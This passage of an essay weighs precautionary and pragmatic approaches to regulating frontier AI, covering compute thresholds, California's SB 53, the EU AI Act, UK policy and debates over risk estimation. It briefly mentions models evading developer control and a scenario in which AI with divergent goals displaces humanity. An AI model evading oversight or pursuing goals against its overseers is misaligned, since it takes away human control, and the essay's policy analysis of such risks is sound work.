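# Precaution, pragmatism and national competition in frontier AI regulation: can courts and regulators govern AI?

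## Who can make rules for AI, and what the dispute is about

Frontier AI regulation consists of the statutes, government orders, agency rules and court decisions that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models and the products that companies build on them. Governments disagree about how much they need. One camp wants to place new duties on developers under the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against serious harm before the evidence is conclusive. The opposing camp prefers regulatory pragmatism, which means applying existing law first, adding rules only where that law has a demonstrated gap, and keeping the new rules easy to revise.

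### Frontier models and the firms that use them

A general-purpose model is an AI program that can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing computer code or making images. A narrow model might only play chess. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses the term in roughly that sense, as did the companies that signed safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. The definition is not settled, however, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that some critics reject the term as hype that draws attention from actual harms to hypothetical doomsday scenarios.

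A frontier that keeps moving is awkward to write into a statute, because a company needs to know before it starts training whether the duties will apply. Lawmakers have therefore reached for something they can count, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, while a US presidential order, Executive Order 14110, set reporting thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning along with the original training run. (The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy.)

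Training compute is only a proxy for capability, and it is becoming a weaker one. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve results by letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it, which a training threshold does not measure. California's legislators seem to have expected this kind of problem, since they told the Department of Technology to reassess the definition by January 2027 and every year after that. They also conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk.

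A model is not yet a product. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. The developer is the organisation that builds the model, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. Take a bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers. It will probably not train a model of its own. It rents one from a developer, perhaps through a software firm that adapts the model to banking, and the customer who types a question at midnight is the user. The EU's AI Act, a general statute on AI, gives separate duties to model providers, system providers and deployers, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. (The vocabulary is not uniform. In SB 53 "deploy" means making a frontier model available to a third party, so in California it is the developer who deploys.)

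The chain matters because the parties along it know and control different things. The developer knows what went into the training data and how the model did in internal tests. The bank knows what its customers ask and how a wrong answer could harm them. Some problems are much easier for the developer to fix. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data. The developer can restrain the model once; otherwise, every firm downstream would have to build its own overlapping safeguard. The same article warns that software suppliers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users, who lack the practical control to do it.

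Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it, and many others in many industries build on the result. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it. A banking supervisor can examine a bank's chatbot and a medical regulator can examine a diagnostic tool, but the same model may underlie both, and supervising it may be neither body's job. The model may also come from abroad. The United States and China together produced almost nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024, so most other governments are making rules for technology that companies build in other countries.

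### Legislature, executive, regulator, court

A legislature has the widest powers of the four. It can impose duties, ban a practice, set up a new regulator, or change who pays when something goes wrong. But major statutes typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve from month to month.

The executive, meaning a president or ministers and their departments, can act within days. It can direct agencies, decide what the state buys and, where the law allows, restrict exports. But it has only the powers that the constitution and existing statutes give it, and the next government can reverse its decisions. For example, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

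Regulators are public bodies with specialist staff. Depending on their statutes, they can write detailed rules, demand documents, inspect premises, license products and fine offenders. A regulator without the relevant power can do little more than publish guidance. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of a power to stop one.

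Courts decide the disputes that people bring to them. A judge can award compensation, order a company to stop what it is doing, apply an old statute to facts its drafters did not foresee, and in many countries overrule the other three institutions when they exceed their powers. But a court needs a claimant who knows they have suffered a loss, can identify who caused it, and has the money and patience to sue. *The Developing Law of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) contrasts liability, which compensates individuals, with regulation by expert agencies, which is generally forward-looking and weighs benefits and harms for the public as a whole.

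### Before or after, general or by industry

An ex ante rule is a duty that applies before harm occurs, such as testing, registration or licensing. For example, a drug company must satisfy the medicines regulator before it sells a pill. An ex post remedy is a sanction or payment that follows harm, such as the damages a court orders a driver to pay for causing a crash. Ex ante rules also need penalties, but a company can break an ex ante rule without anybody getting hurt.

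Economists long treated lawsuits and regulation as alternatives and recommended whichever was cheaper to run. The threat of a lawsuit is enough to make people careful when they cut down a tree in the garden, so no permit system is needed, but for air pollution it is cheaper to write rules than to have every victim sue every polluter. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, observed that in practice governments very often use both. For example, American drug makers must test a medicine before the Food and Drug Administration licenses it, and patients can still sue them afterwards.

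Laws on AI also differ in breadth. A horizontal law covers AI in all industries, much as a general ban on misleading advertising applies to both bakeries and airlines. A sectoral law covers one industry or one kind of harm, as pilot licensing covers only aviation. The AI Act is horizontal. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, and the high-risk level includes exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery.

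There is a decent case both for regulating AI sector by sector and for regulating it through common rules. An AI system that diagnoses disease raises questions in health law, one that steers a car raises them in tort law (the law of compensation for injuries), and one that screens job applicants raises them in employment law. Each involves different professionals and different losses. Kaminski concludes from this that there will never be a single general law of AI. But she also sees regulators converging on a common baseline, because certain complaints recur wherever organisations use these systems: nobody can see how the system reached its answer, people use it to avoid accountability, and it can entrench existing discrimination.

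### Three kinds of harm

Arguments about AI rules often go wrong because the two sides have different injuries in mind.

Courts are most familiar with harm to an identifiable person. Someone might use an image tool to make a sexual picture of a woman without her consent, or a hospital's software might recommend the wrong dose and make a patient ill. In such cases there is a known victim, a loss, and at least an initial list of possible defendants, though with AI that list can be long. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that it can be hard to trace an injury to a particular design choice. They regard it as an open question whether existing liability law will be adequate.

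Diffuse harm to rights or markets leaves no such obvious victim. Suppose a CV-sorting tool marks down applicants from one district by a few points. Thousands of people each become slightly less likely to get an interview, hardly any find out, and none could easily prove that the tool was the reason they didn't get the job. The European Commission justifies the AI Act partly on similar grounds, saying that it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it difficult to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly. Kaminski compares such harms to pollution. They are hard to measure and trace, they fall on many people who would struggle to organise a claim, and some are still only risks of future injury, which courts are reluctant to compensate.

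Catastrophic harm is death, injury or destruction on a large scale. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributed. The model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

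Legislators had to set the threshold somewhere, and they chose 50. Harms in this category differ from the others because compensation does so little to remedy them. Some of the victims would be dead, and the damages could exceed everything the company owns. The evidence is also thinner. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for some AI risks, including the misuse of AI-generated media, but for others, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. An institution that handles a wrongful dose well may be useless against a biased hiring tool or an engineered pathogen, so success or failure with one kind of harm is little guide to how it would handle the others.

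### When, through whom, and at what cost

The dispute comes down to three questions: when governments should act, through which institutions, and at what cost in investment and innovation.

It is hard to decide when to regulate AI because capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects arrives slowly, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm it could have prevented. Much of the disagreement is about which of these errors is easier to reverse. Kaminski argues that even ordinary risk regulation is not neutral, because it assumes that society will use the technology and only needs to make minor corrections to it.

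The standard starting point for choosing between courts and regulators is an economic analysis of accidents that was not about AI. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four factors that decide between lawsuits after harm and regulation before it: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that either approach can work better than the other, and that using both is generally better. For AI, the four factors point in different directions. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability. But a company might cause more damage than it could pay for, and victims might never learn what happened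 to them, both of which favour regulation.

Strict AI rules can impose compliance costs and put companies and countries at a disadvantage to less regulated rivals. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and governments that see AI as a strategic industry face a similar temptation to put competition with other countries ahead of caution. Companies can also move to avoid stricter rules. California's legislators tried to limit the burden by reserving the heaviest duties in SB 53 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, the Commons committee holds that AI will not spread through the British economy if people do not trust it, and if that is right, weak safeguards also have economic costs.

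The European Union has gone furthest towards imposing early duties that apply across sectors, stating that existing legislation is "insufficient" for the challenges AI brings. In the United States, Congress has passed no general AI statute, and federal officials have intervened in some model releases case by case. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says California has become the "test bed" for frontier model governance. Britain has no single AI statute and relies on existing laws and regulators in fields such as data protection, product safety and competition.

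A country's stated position on AI is often a poor guide to its conduct, as Britain shows. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how ministers with a "pro-innovation" strategy told existing regulators to use a light touch, and how a new government promised in 2024 to legislate for frontier AI but had not done so a year later. In September 2026 a government spokesperson conceded that current rules might not be enough for more capable AI (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026). The next month the government tabled a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended sector-based oversight and rejected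 mandatory outside testing before release, arguing that Britain depends on American systems and should not make them harder to get (*Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, EconoTimes). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had already described a government that presents itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

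There is a similar mismatch in the EU. The AI Act has a reputation as the world's strictest AI law, yet the European Commission says that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. And the AI Omnibus, which the EU presented as simplification, added a ninth ban to the Act, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

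## What the precautionary principle requires

West German officials developed the precautionary principle in the 1970s to deal with acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. Governments have since written it into treaties on climate, chemicals and biodiversity, but have never agreed on a single text. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that more than twenty definitions exist and compares the weak, strong and super-strong versions.

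### Three versions and one model

The weak form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under this principle, "lack of full scientific certainty" about a threat of serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against it. The strong form is the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in 1998. They wanted precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The super-strong form is a 2002 formulation by the environmentalist Brent Blackwelder. Under his version, an activity that poses a risk of significant damage of uncertain nature or likelihood must stop "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will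 not occur".

| | Weak (Rio) | Strong (Wingspread) | Super-strong (Blackwelder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Serious or irreversible | Any threat to health or environment | Significant |
| Cost of precautions | Must be cost-effective | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Burden of proof | Not stated | On the proponent | On the proponent |
| Standard of proof | Not stated, but regulators may act without full certainty | Not stated | Proof that no damage will occur |

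Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, and some experts think it could help an attacker shut down a power grid. Others disagree, pointing out that skilled attackers already have good tools and that grid operators could use the model to find and fix the grid's weaknesses.

A regulator who follows the Rio text cannot dismiss the warning just because the experts disagree. It has to look for measures that are worth their cost, perhaps another month of testing or a period in which only grid operators get access. If every available measure would cost more than it is likely to save, the release goes ahead. Kaivanto reads "cost-effective" as meaning that benefits exceed costs, which makes the weak form fairly close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, calls this version "unobjectionable and important" in *The Paralyzing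 Principle* (2002).

Under the Wingspread text, the developer has to make the case for safety. The signatories did not specify how strong that case must be or mention cost, so much depends on who runs the regulator. A lenient official might accept a clean set of test results, while a strict one could keep asking for more tests.

Under Blackwelder's version, the model would never be released, because no test can show that nobody will ever misuse a piece of software. Kaivanto points out that a literal reading demands 100% certainty, which is more than an American jury needs to convict someone of murder. The same rule would have kept ordinary network-scanning tools off the market. People who argue about precaution and AI often don't say which version they mean, which matters because the versions range from a weak form that hardly anyone objects to, to a super-strong one that hardly anyone could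 tolerate.

### The argument for acting early

The case for going further than Rio on frontier AI runs roughly as follows:

1. The harm could be catastrophic or irreversible.
2. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is.
3. Governments that wait for proof may lose the chance to prevent it.
4. So they should act now.

The conclusion follows only with some rule for choosing when the odds are unknown. The usual candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Under option A you either receive $100 or get shot, and under option B you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is probably the better choice.

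The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it suited only unusual situations, with three features: the chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares very little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and faces outcomes on the other side that nobody could accept. Gardiner turned these into a version of the precautionary principle and added that the threat must be realistic. (Otherwise the possibility of an alien invasion would dictate the defence budget.)

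The condition about gains is hard to meet with AI. If precautions require giving up almost nothing, a government should clearly take them and the rule is trivial, but precautions rarely require so little. Sunstein observes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing very large gains in money, health and safety, which people do care about.

Sunstein therefore also asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much a regulator gives up by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a technology would bring at best $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst a $10 million loss, with no way to tell which is more likely. Maximin requires a ban, which seems silly. If the worst case were thousands of deaths and the best case a slightly better search engine, a ban would look sensible even without knowing the probabilities. Sunstein's method needs some idea of how much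 worse one outcome is than another, and it can fail if the losses are hard to compare.

In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive in four circumstances: when the worst case is very bad and reasonably likely; when it is very unlikely but so bad that the expected loss still justifies eliminating it; when the distribution of outcomes has a fat tail, so that very bad results are more probable than merely bad ones; and when nobody can assign probabilities. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already covers the first two, so maximin adds something only in the last two. Even then, Sunstein warns, a regulator who follows it may forgo a "miracle", a gain as extreme as the disaster and just as hard to predict.

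### How bad the harm has to be

One way to limit precaution is to reserve it for the worst harms. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would apply it only to systemic ruin, meaning damage that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, such as human extinction. For everything else they accept ordinary risk management, including cost-benefit analysis. Where ruin is possible, they require the proponent of an activity to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

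They give two arguments for treating ruin differently. The first is about repetition. If each gamble carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* independent gambles is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A risk of one in 10,000 sounds tolerable, but after 7,000 such gambles the chance of ruin is about even, and after 50,000 it is over 99%, even though each gamble looked reasonable when somebody approved it. This is a good reply to a developer who says that the latest model adds only a little risk, but it assumes that the risk per release stays the same. If every release carried half the risk of the one before, starting at one in 10,000, the total would never exceed two in 10,000. So the argument depends on whether safety work is reducing the risk per release faster than the releases accumulate.

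The other, weaker argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a paper on how US agencies should handle extreme risks, finds it implausible to treat extinction as infinitely bad, since people routinely accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. Treating it that way also makes it impossible to rank policies. A careful licensing system that left a 0.01% chance of extinction would be judged exactly as bad as unregulated development that left a 10% chance.

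By this standard, the power grid case probably does not qualify as ruin. A regional blackout can kill people, but engineers restore the power. Taleb and colleagues would ask whether the damage could spread through connected systems worldwide. Experts can study that without estimating how likely an attack is. California's threshold of 50 deaths for a catastrophic AI risk is far below ruin in this sense.

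Narrowing the principle does not guarantee good decisions, either. Taleb and colleagues concluded that governments should severely limit genetically modified crops, which they considered a greater systemic danger than nuclear power. Gardiner also thought that maximin suited these crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster said the same of nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that both examples now "look badly out of date".

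### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we can put a number on the odds, from uncertainty, where we can't. John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time as examples of uncertainty, writing, "We simply do not know." Sunstein thinks such uncertainty is rare in regulation but real, and that the chance of AI causing horrific harm within fifty years may be an example.

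Phillips-Robins thinks the idea is incoherent for anyone who has to make policy. A pedestrian at a crossing who declines to name the odds of being hit must still choose between walking and waiting, and either choice reflects a judgment about the odds. Officials are in the same position, since doing nothing is also a choice. Decision theorists add the "Dutch book" argument. Suppose a man pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is a blackout, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if there isn't. He has spent $1.20 and will get back $1 whatever happens. The only way to avoid sure losses like this is to hold beliefs that obey the rules of probability.

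Sunstein replies that probabilities inferred from people's choices do not amount to knowledge. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but nobody would base policy on those probabilities.

Both have a point, but for much of regulation the disagreement matters less than it seems. Suppose that holding back the model would cost $50 million and would prevent an attack that would otherwise do $10 billion of damage. Holding it back is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 0.5%, so the regulator only needs to know whether the probability is above or below that threshold. If the experts' estimates range from 1% to 5%, holding the model back is worthwhile on any of them. Sunstein calls this kind of case bounded uncertainty. If they range from 0.01% to 10%, the estimates don't settle the question, and insisting that the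 regulator must have *some* number in mind will not help much.

The paper *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI risk analysis involves "radical uncertainty", a worse kind of ignorance in which analysts cannot even imagine all the relevant events. This is a problem for cost-benefit analysis, but also for maximin, because nobody can avoid the worst outcome without knowing what it is.

The sharpest dispute is about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate of the risk. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do for car accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI or anything similar. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, whose physics they understand and whose smaller impacts they have often seen. There is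 no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, and forecasters' judgments vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Even so, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, while the median trained forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more.

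We also can't use a track record to decide which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who makes the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better. A forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks could therefore have an excellent record. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these risk estimates. In their view, governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

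Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law, and that governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without precise odds. That seems right. Tokson also thinks that forecasters can estimate extinction risk by multiplying the probabilities of three events: someone builds an AI more capable than humans, its goals diverge from ours, and it then displaces us, as humans and invasive species have displaced other animals.

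This second reply is much less convincing. The historical parallels are relevant, but they don't supply numbers. If reasonable people could give each of the three parts a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, the product could be anything from 0.1% to 73%, so the method doesn't settle the disagreement it was meant to settle. Tokson also recommends maximin because the odds are unknown, yet relies on a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave extinction or something equivalent a chance of 10% or more. If officials could trust the 10% figure, they wouldn't need maximin, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify drastic action.

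Narayanan and Kapoor also have a consistency problem. They write that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk, but a reader commented under the essay that someone who thinks these risks cannot be estimated is in no position to say so. They reply to the general worry about symmetry that the burden lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it does not follow from anything about forecasting.

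A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus offered a more modest defence in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that explicit probabilities let people check afterwards who was right about AI progress, and that they work alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, so the disagreement here is smaller than their title suggests. Their objection that extinction forecasts are unreliable also applies much less to attacks on the power grid, and it is no reason to ignore risks that can be measured. Hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and a developer can test whether a model helps people attack a simulated control system.

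### What waiting is worth

The claim that proof may come too late is strongest for extinction, because the disaster itself would be the proof. Robert van Lierop of Vanuatu made this point on behalf of small island states during the 1991 climate negotiations, saying of conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

For harm short of extinction, Sunstein has defended precaution with an idea from finance. An investor may pay for an option, the right to buy or sell later, so that they can learn more before deciding. He argues that a society facing an irreversible loss should likewise be willing to pay something to keep its choices open. Suppose a model is worth 100 if it is safe and will do 1,000 of damage if it is not, and there is a 5% chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it now is worth 95 − 50 = 45 on average. If six months of testing would show for certain whether it is safe but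 reduce the benefits by 10, then waiting, and releasing it only if it is safe, is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 on average. The option to decide later is therefore worth about 40.

Suppose instead that the developer can withdraw a dangerous model after it has done only 20 of damage. Releasing it immediately is then worth 95 − 1 = 94, and waiting is a mistake. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether anyone can undo the release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch off access, though it cannot reverse an attack that has already happened. Once a company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot get the copies back, so precaution is easier to justify for published weights than for a model that the company hosts itself.

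Both calculations assume that we learn something by waiting. If laboratory testing cannot reveal how attackers will use the model, six months of it tells us very little. The same reasoning can also support delaying regulation. Sunstein notes that problems of ignorance often become measurable risks over time, which may be a reason for an agency to wait. He quotes US government guidance that allowed agencies to defer a rule while they gathered data but warned that delay has costs too. A rule that creates a large bureaucracy or drives developers abroad may also be hard to reverse. Irreversibility therefore counts against whichever choice would do more permanent damage if it proved wrong, and someone still has to work out which choice that is.

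### The paralysis objection

Sunstein's more basic complaint about the strong form, in the 2002 article, is that a regulator who applied it consistently could not do anything, because every course of action carries some risk, "including no step at all". Strict testing of medicines protects people from dangerous drugs but also delays patients' access to good ones. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal.

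Even spending money is risky, since poorer societies tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates that one person dies for every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory cost, without endorsing any of them. In 2001 the US government was considering a new limit on arsenic in drinking water that would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. At $7 million per death, the expense could cause about 30 deaths. But keeping the old limit could, in the worst case, cause over 100 deaths a year. So a regulator who looks only at possible harm has grounds to reject both the old limit and the new one.

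Phillips-Robins makes the same point about AI, which might cure terrible diseases or might destroy humanity. In the power grid case, holding back the model keeps it from attackers and also from the engineers who would use it to find weaknesses. A precautionary regulator who looks only at the attackers has simply left out half of the risks. (The rival innovation principle, under which lawmakers must count what a rule prevents, is partly a response to this habit.)

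Defenders of precaution can fall back on the Rio version, which Sunstein accepts, but they would then give up most of what Wingspread added. They can also say that the principle corrects officials' tendency to neglect dangers that will appear only after they have left office. Sunstein concedes that this is sometimes true, but notes that it is also easy to neglect the people a blocked technology would have helped, who usually never find out that they missed a benefit.

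A better reply is that the risks on both sides are not always the same size. If one choice could end in systemic ruin and the other only in slower growth, the risks do not cancel out. Phillips-Robins answers that AI might also prevent catastrophes such as pandemics, so there may be a risk of ruin on both sides. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban on advanced AI, but a weak one to holding back a single model for two months, unless there is some reason to think that the delay would determine whether such a catastrophe is prevented.

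Paralysis is therefore a good argument against applying the strong form universally, but a poor one against precaution in particular cases. Sunstein's own later book, *Laws of Fear* (2005), supports this distinction. It proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability, with regulators choosing the cheapest effective measures.

Officials must still decide which precautions to take. They could require more tests, restrict access, demand better security or stop the release, but none of these would eliminate the worst case. Phillips-Robins complains that the principle amounts to little more than "Do something!" and recommends starting with cost-benefit analysis.

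But cost-benefit analysis also gives strange results at the extremes, as Phillips-Robins admits. The judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion. On that figure, it is worth spending $600 million to remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, so anyone who can get officials to take a far-fetched scenario seriously could secure funding. When the distribution of possible harms has a fat tail, the result can also depend almost entirely on where the analyst cuts it off. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to support the numbers with a separate qualitative argument that makes sense on its own. This is sensible advice, though it brings back the kind of judgment that quantification was supposed to constrain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved the problem of how developers should weigh competing goals in deployment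 decisions when uncertainty is high.

### Whether international law already requires it

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. On their account, precaution is a general principle of international law that now extends beyond the environment, and the human right to life obliges states to guard against grave threats even when the evidence is uncertain. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, so the duty would fall on states, which would have to control what companies build.

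Some legal authority supports them. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated precaution as part of the care that states must take when they sponsor seabed mining. In 2024 it said states must apply the precautionary approach to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that a state can violate the right to life by ignoring a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. EU courts apply precaution to health and consumer safety as well as the environment.

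None of these decisions concerned AI, and several of the authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite count against their argument. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. The 2011 tribunal described only a "trend" towards making it customary law. The scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle covers only the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in the context of environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues think that AI developers should have to prove their products safe, but the International Court of Justice held in 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

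The claim therefore overstates current law. It is better understood as an argument that campaigners could put to a human rights court, as others have done over climate change. Even if they won, each government could still decide whether its duty to take reasonable care meant licensing, testing or something milder.

The law offers firmer support for a government that chooses to act early. The World Trade Organization's appeal body has held that a state may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when it sets health policy. A government that restricted an AI product on similar grounds could cite that ruling if a trading partner complained, though the same body has ruled that precaution does not override the text of a trade agreement.

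## What regulatory pragmatism claims

Regulatory pragmatism is mostly the view that existing law should come first, with new rules added only where it has a demonstrated gap. Few supporters use the name. In comments to the White House science office, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) called its version "strategic forbearance", which means applying existing statutes on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI, gathering evidence, and holding off on detailed mandates.

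The idea predates modern AI. In the 1990s the American judge Frank Easterbrook ridiculed internet law as a "Law of the Horse". Courts decide many cases about horse sales and kicks under the ordinary law of contracts and injuries. The law professor Lawrence Lessig replied that targeted adjustments sometimes make sense. IAPP's *No new acronyms required*, an article for privacy professionals, expects AI law to settle between the two positions, with familiar doctrines and "carefully scoped add-ons where gaps are undeniable".

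A pragmatist supports a new rule only if a harm has happened or someone has measured a danger, and existing law falls short even when officials enforce it properly. The rule must also deal with the problem at a reasonable cost and include a review date or some other way to undo it. A pragmatist who never finds a case that meets this test is probably opposed to regulation in general.

Pragmatism can support protective regulation as well as light rules. In *Risk Regulation at Risk*, Shapiro and Glicksman (2003) used the American philosophical tradition of pragmatism to defend health and environmental regulation against critics who relied on cost-benefit analysis. They wanted regulators to set protective rules first and adjust them with experience. AI pragmatists also favour trial and error, but they want to try out the technology before setting rules for it.

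### Three positions that people mistake for it

Permissionless innovation is the view that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models without asking permission first. Its best-known advocate is the policy analyst Adam Thierer. In a 2016 definition that Kaivanto quotes, Thierer would let innovation continue unless someone makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, and would deal with any problems later. Regulatory pragmatism differs in that it defers to existing law, even when that law is strict. For example, American law already requires clinical trials for new drugs, so a pragmatist would enforce that requirement for a drug designed by an AI system. Under permissionless innovation, the requirement is an exception that someone has to justify.

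Thierer does allow exceptions. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) accepts the strictest controls where harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life, and gives autonomous weapons as an example. Read literally, the "or" in that list would allow the strictest controls for any catastrophic harm, however improbable, which is more precaution than Thierer can have intended.

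The European Risk Forum proposed the innovation principle in a 2013 open letter, in which it urged the EU to assess "and address" the effect of regulatory decisions on innovation. ECNH (2019), a Swiss federal ethics committee, describes the forum as a think tank closely allied with the chemical, tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. The word "address" can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, officials must count lost innovation among a rule's disadvantages. Kaivanto thinks this fits comfortably with the Rio version of precaution, and a pragmatist can accept it too. On the strong reading, officials must prevent the loss, regardless of what the rule would have achieved.

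Kaivanto places the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, at the opposite extreme from super-strong precaution because it urged governments in its 2019 report on AI not to let "speculative concerns" hold back concrete benefits. That seems a little unfair, since ITIF's summary of the principle includes "guardrails, where necessary", and in the report it recommended algorithmic accountability and sector-by-sector solutions, a position close to pragmatism.

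Neither reading binds a court. The innovation principle is not anchored in law, as OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* notes, whereas the precautionary principle is in the EU treaties. *Innovation, precaution, and sustainable development in EU environmental law* (Reins and Ala-Lahti, 2025) calls the innovation principle superfluous because the principles of precaution and sustainable development already apply to innovation.

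Opposition to regulation as such is easiest to recognise when somebody finds a gap. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Such a moratorium contradicts pragmatism unless Congress fills the gaps itself, because it would stop states from acting on even the best evidence. In *A Moving Target*, an essay published the next day, Leicht welcomed the vote because governments might need to act urgently at any point. He also argued that nobody yet knows enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively.

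### The argument, premise by premise

The case for pragmatism has four premises:

1. AI does harm through particular uses.
2. Existing law already covers most of those uses.
3. Rules that legislators write before they understand the failures fix the wrong thing and are hard to remove.
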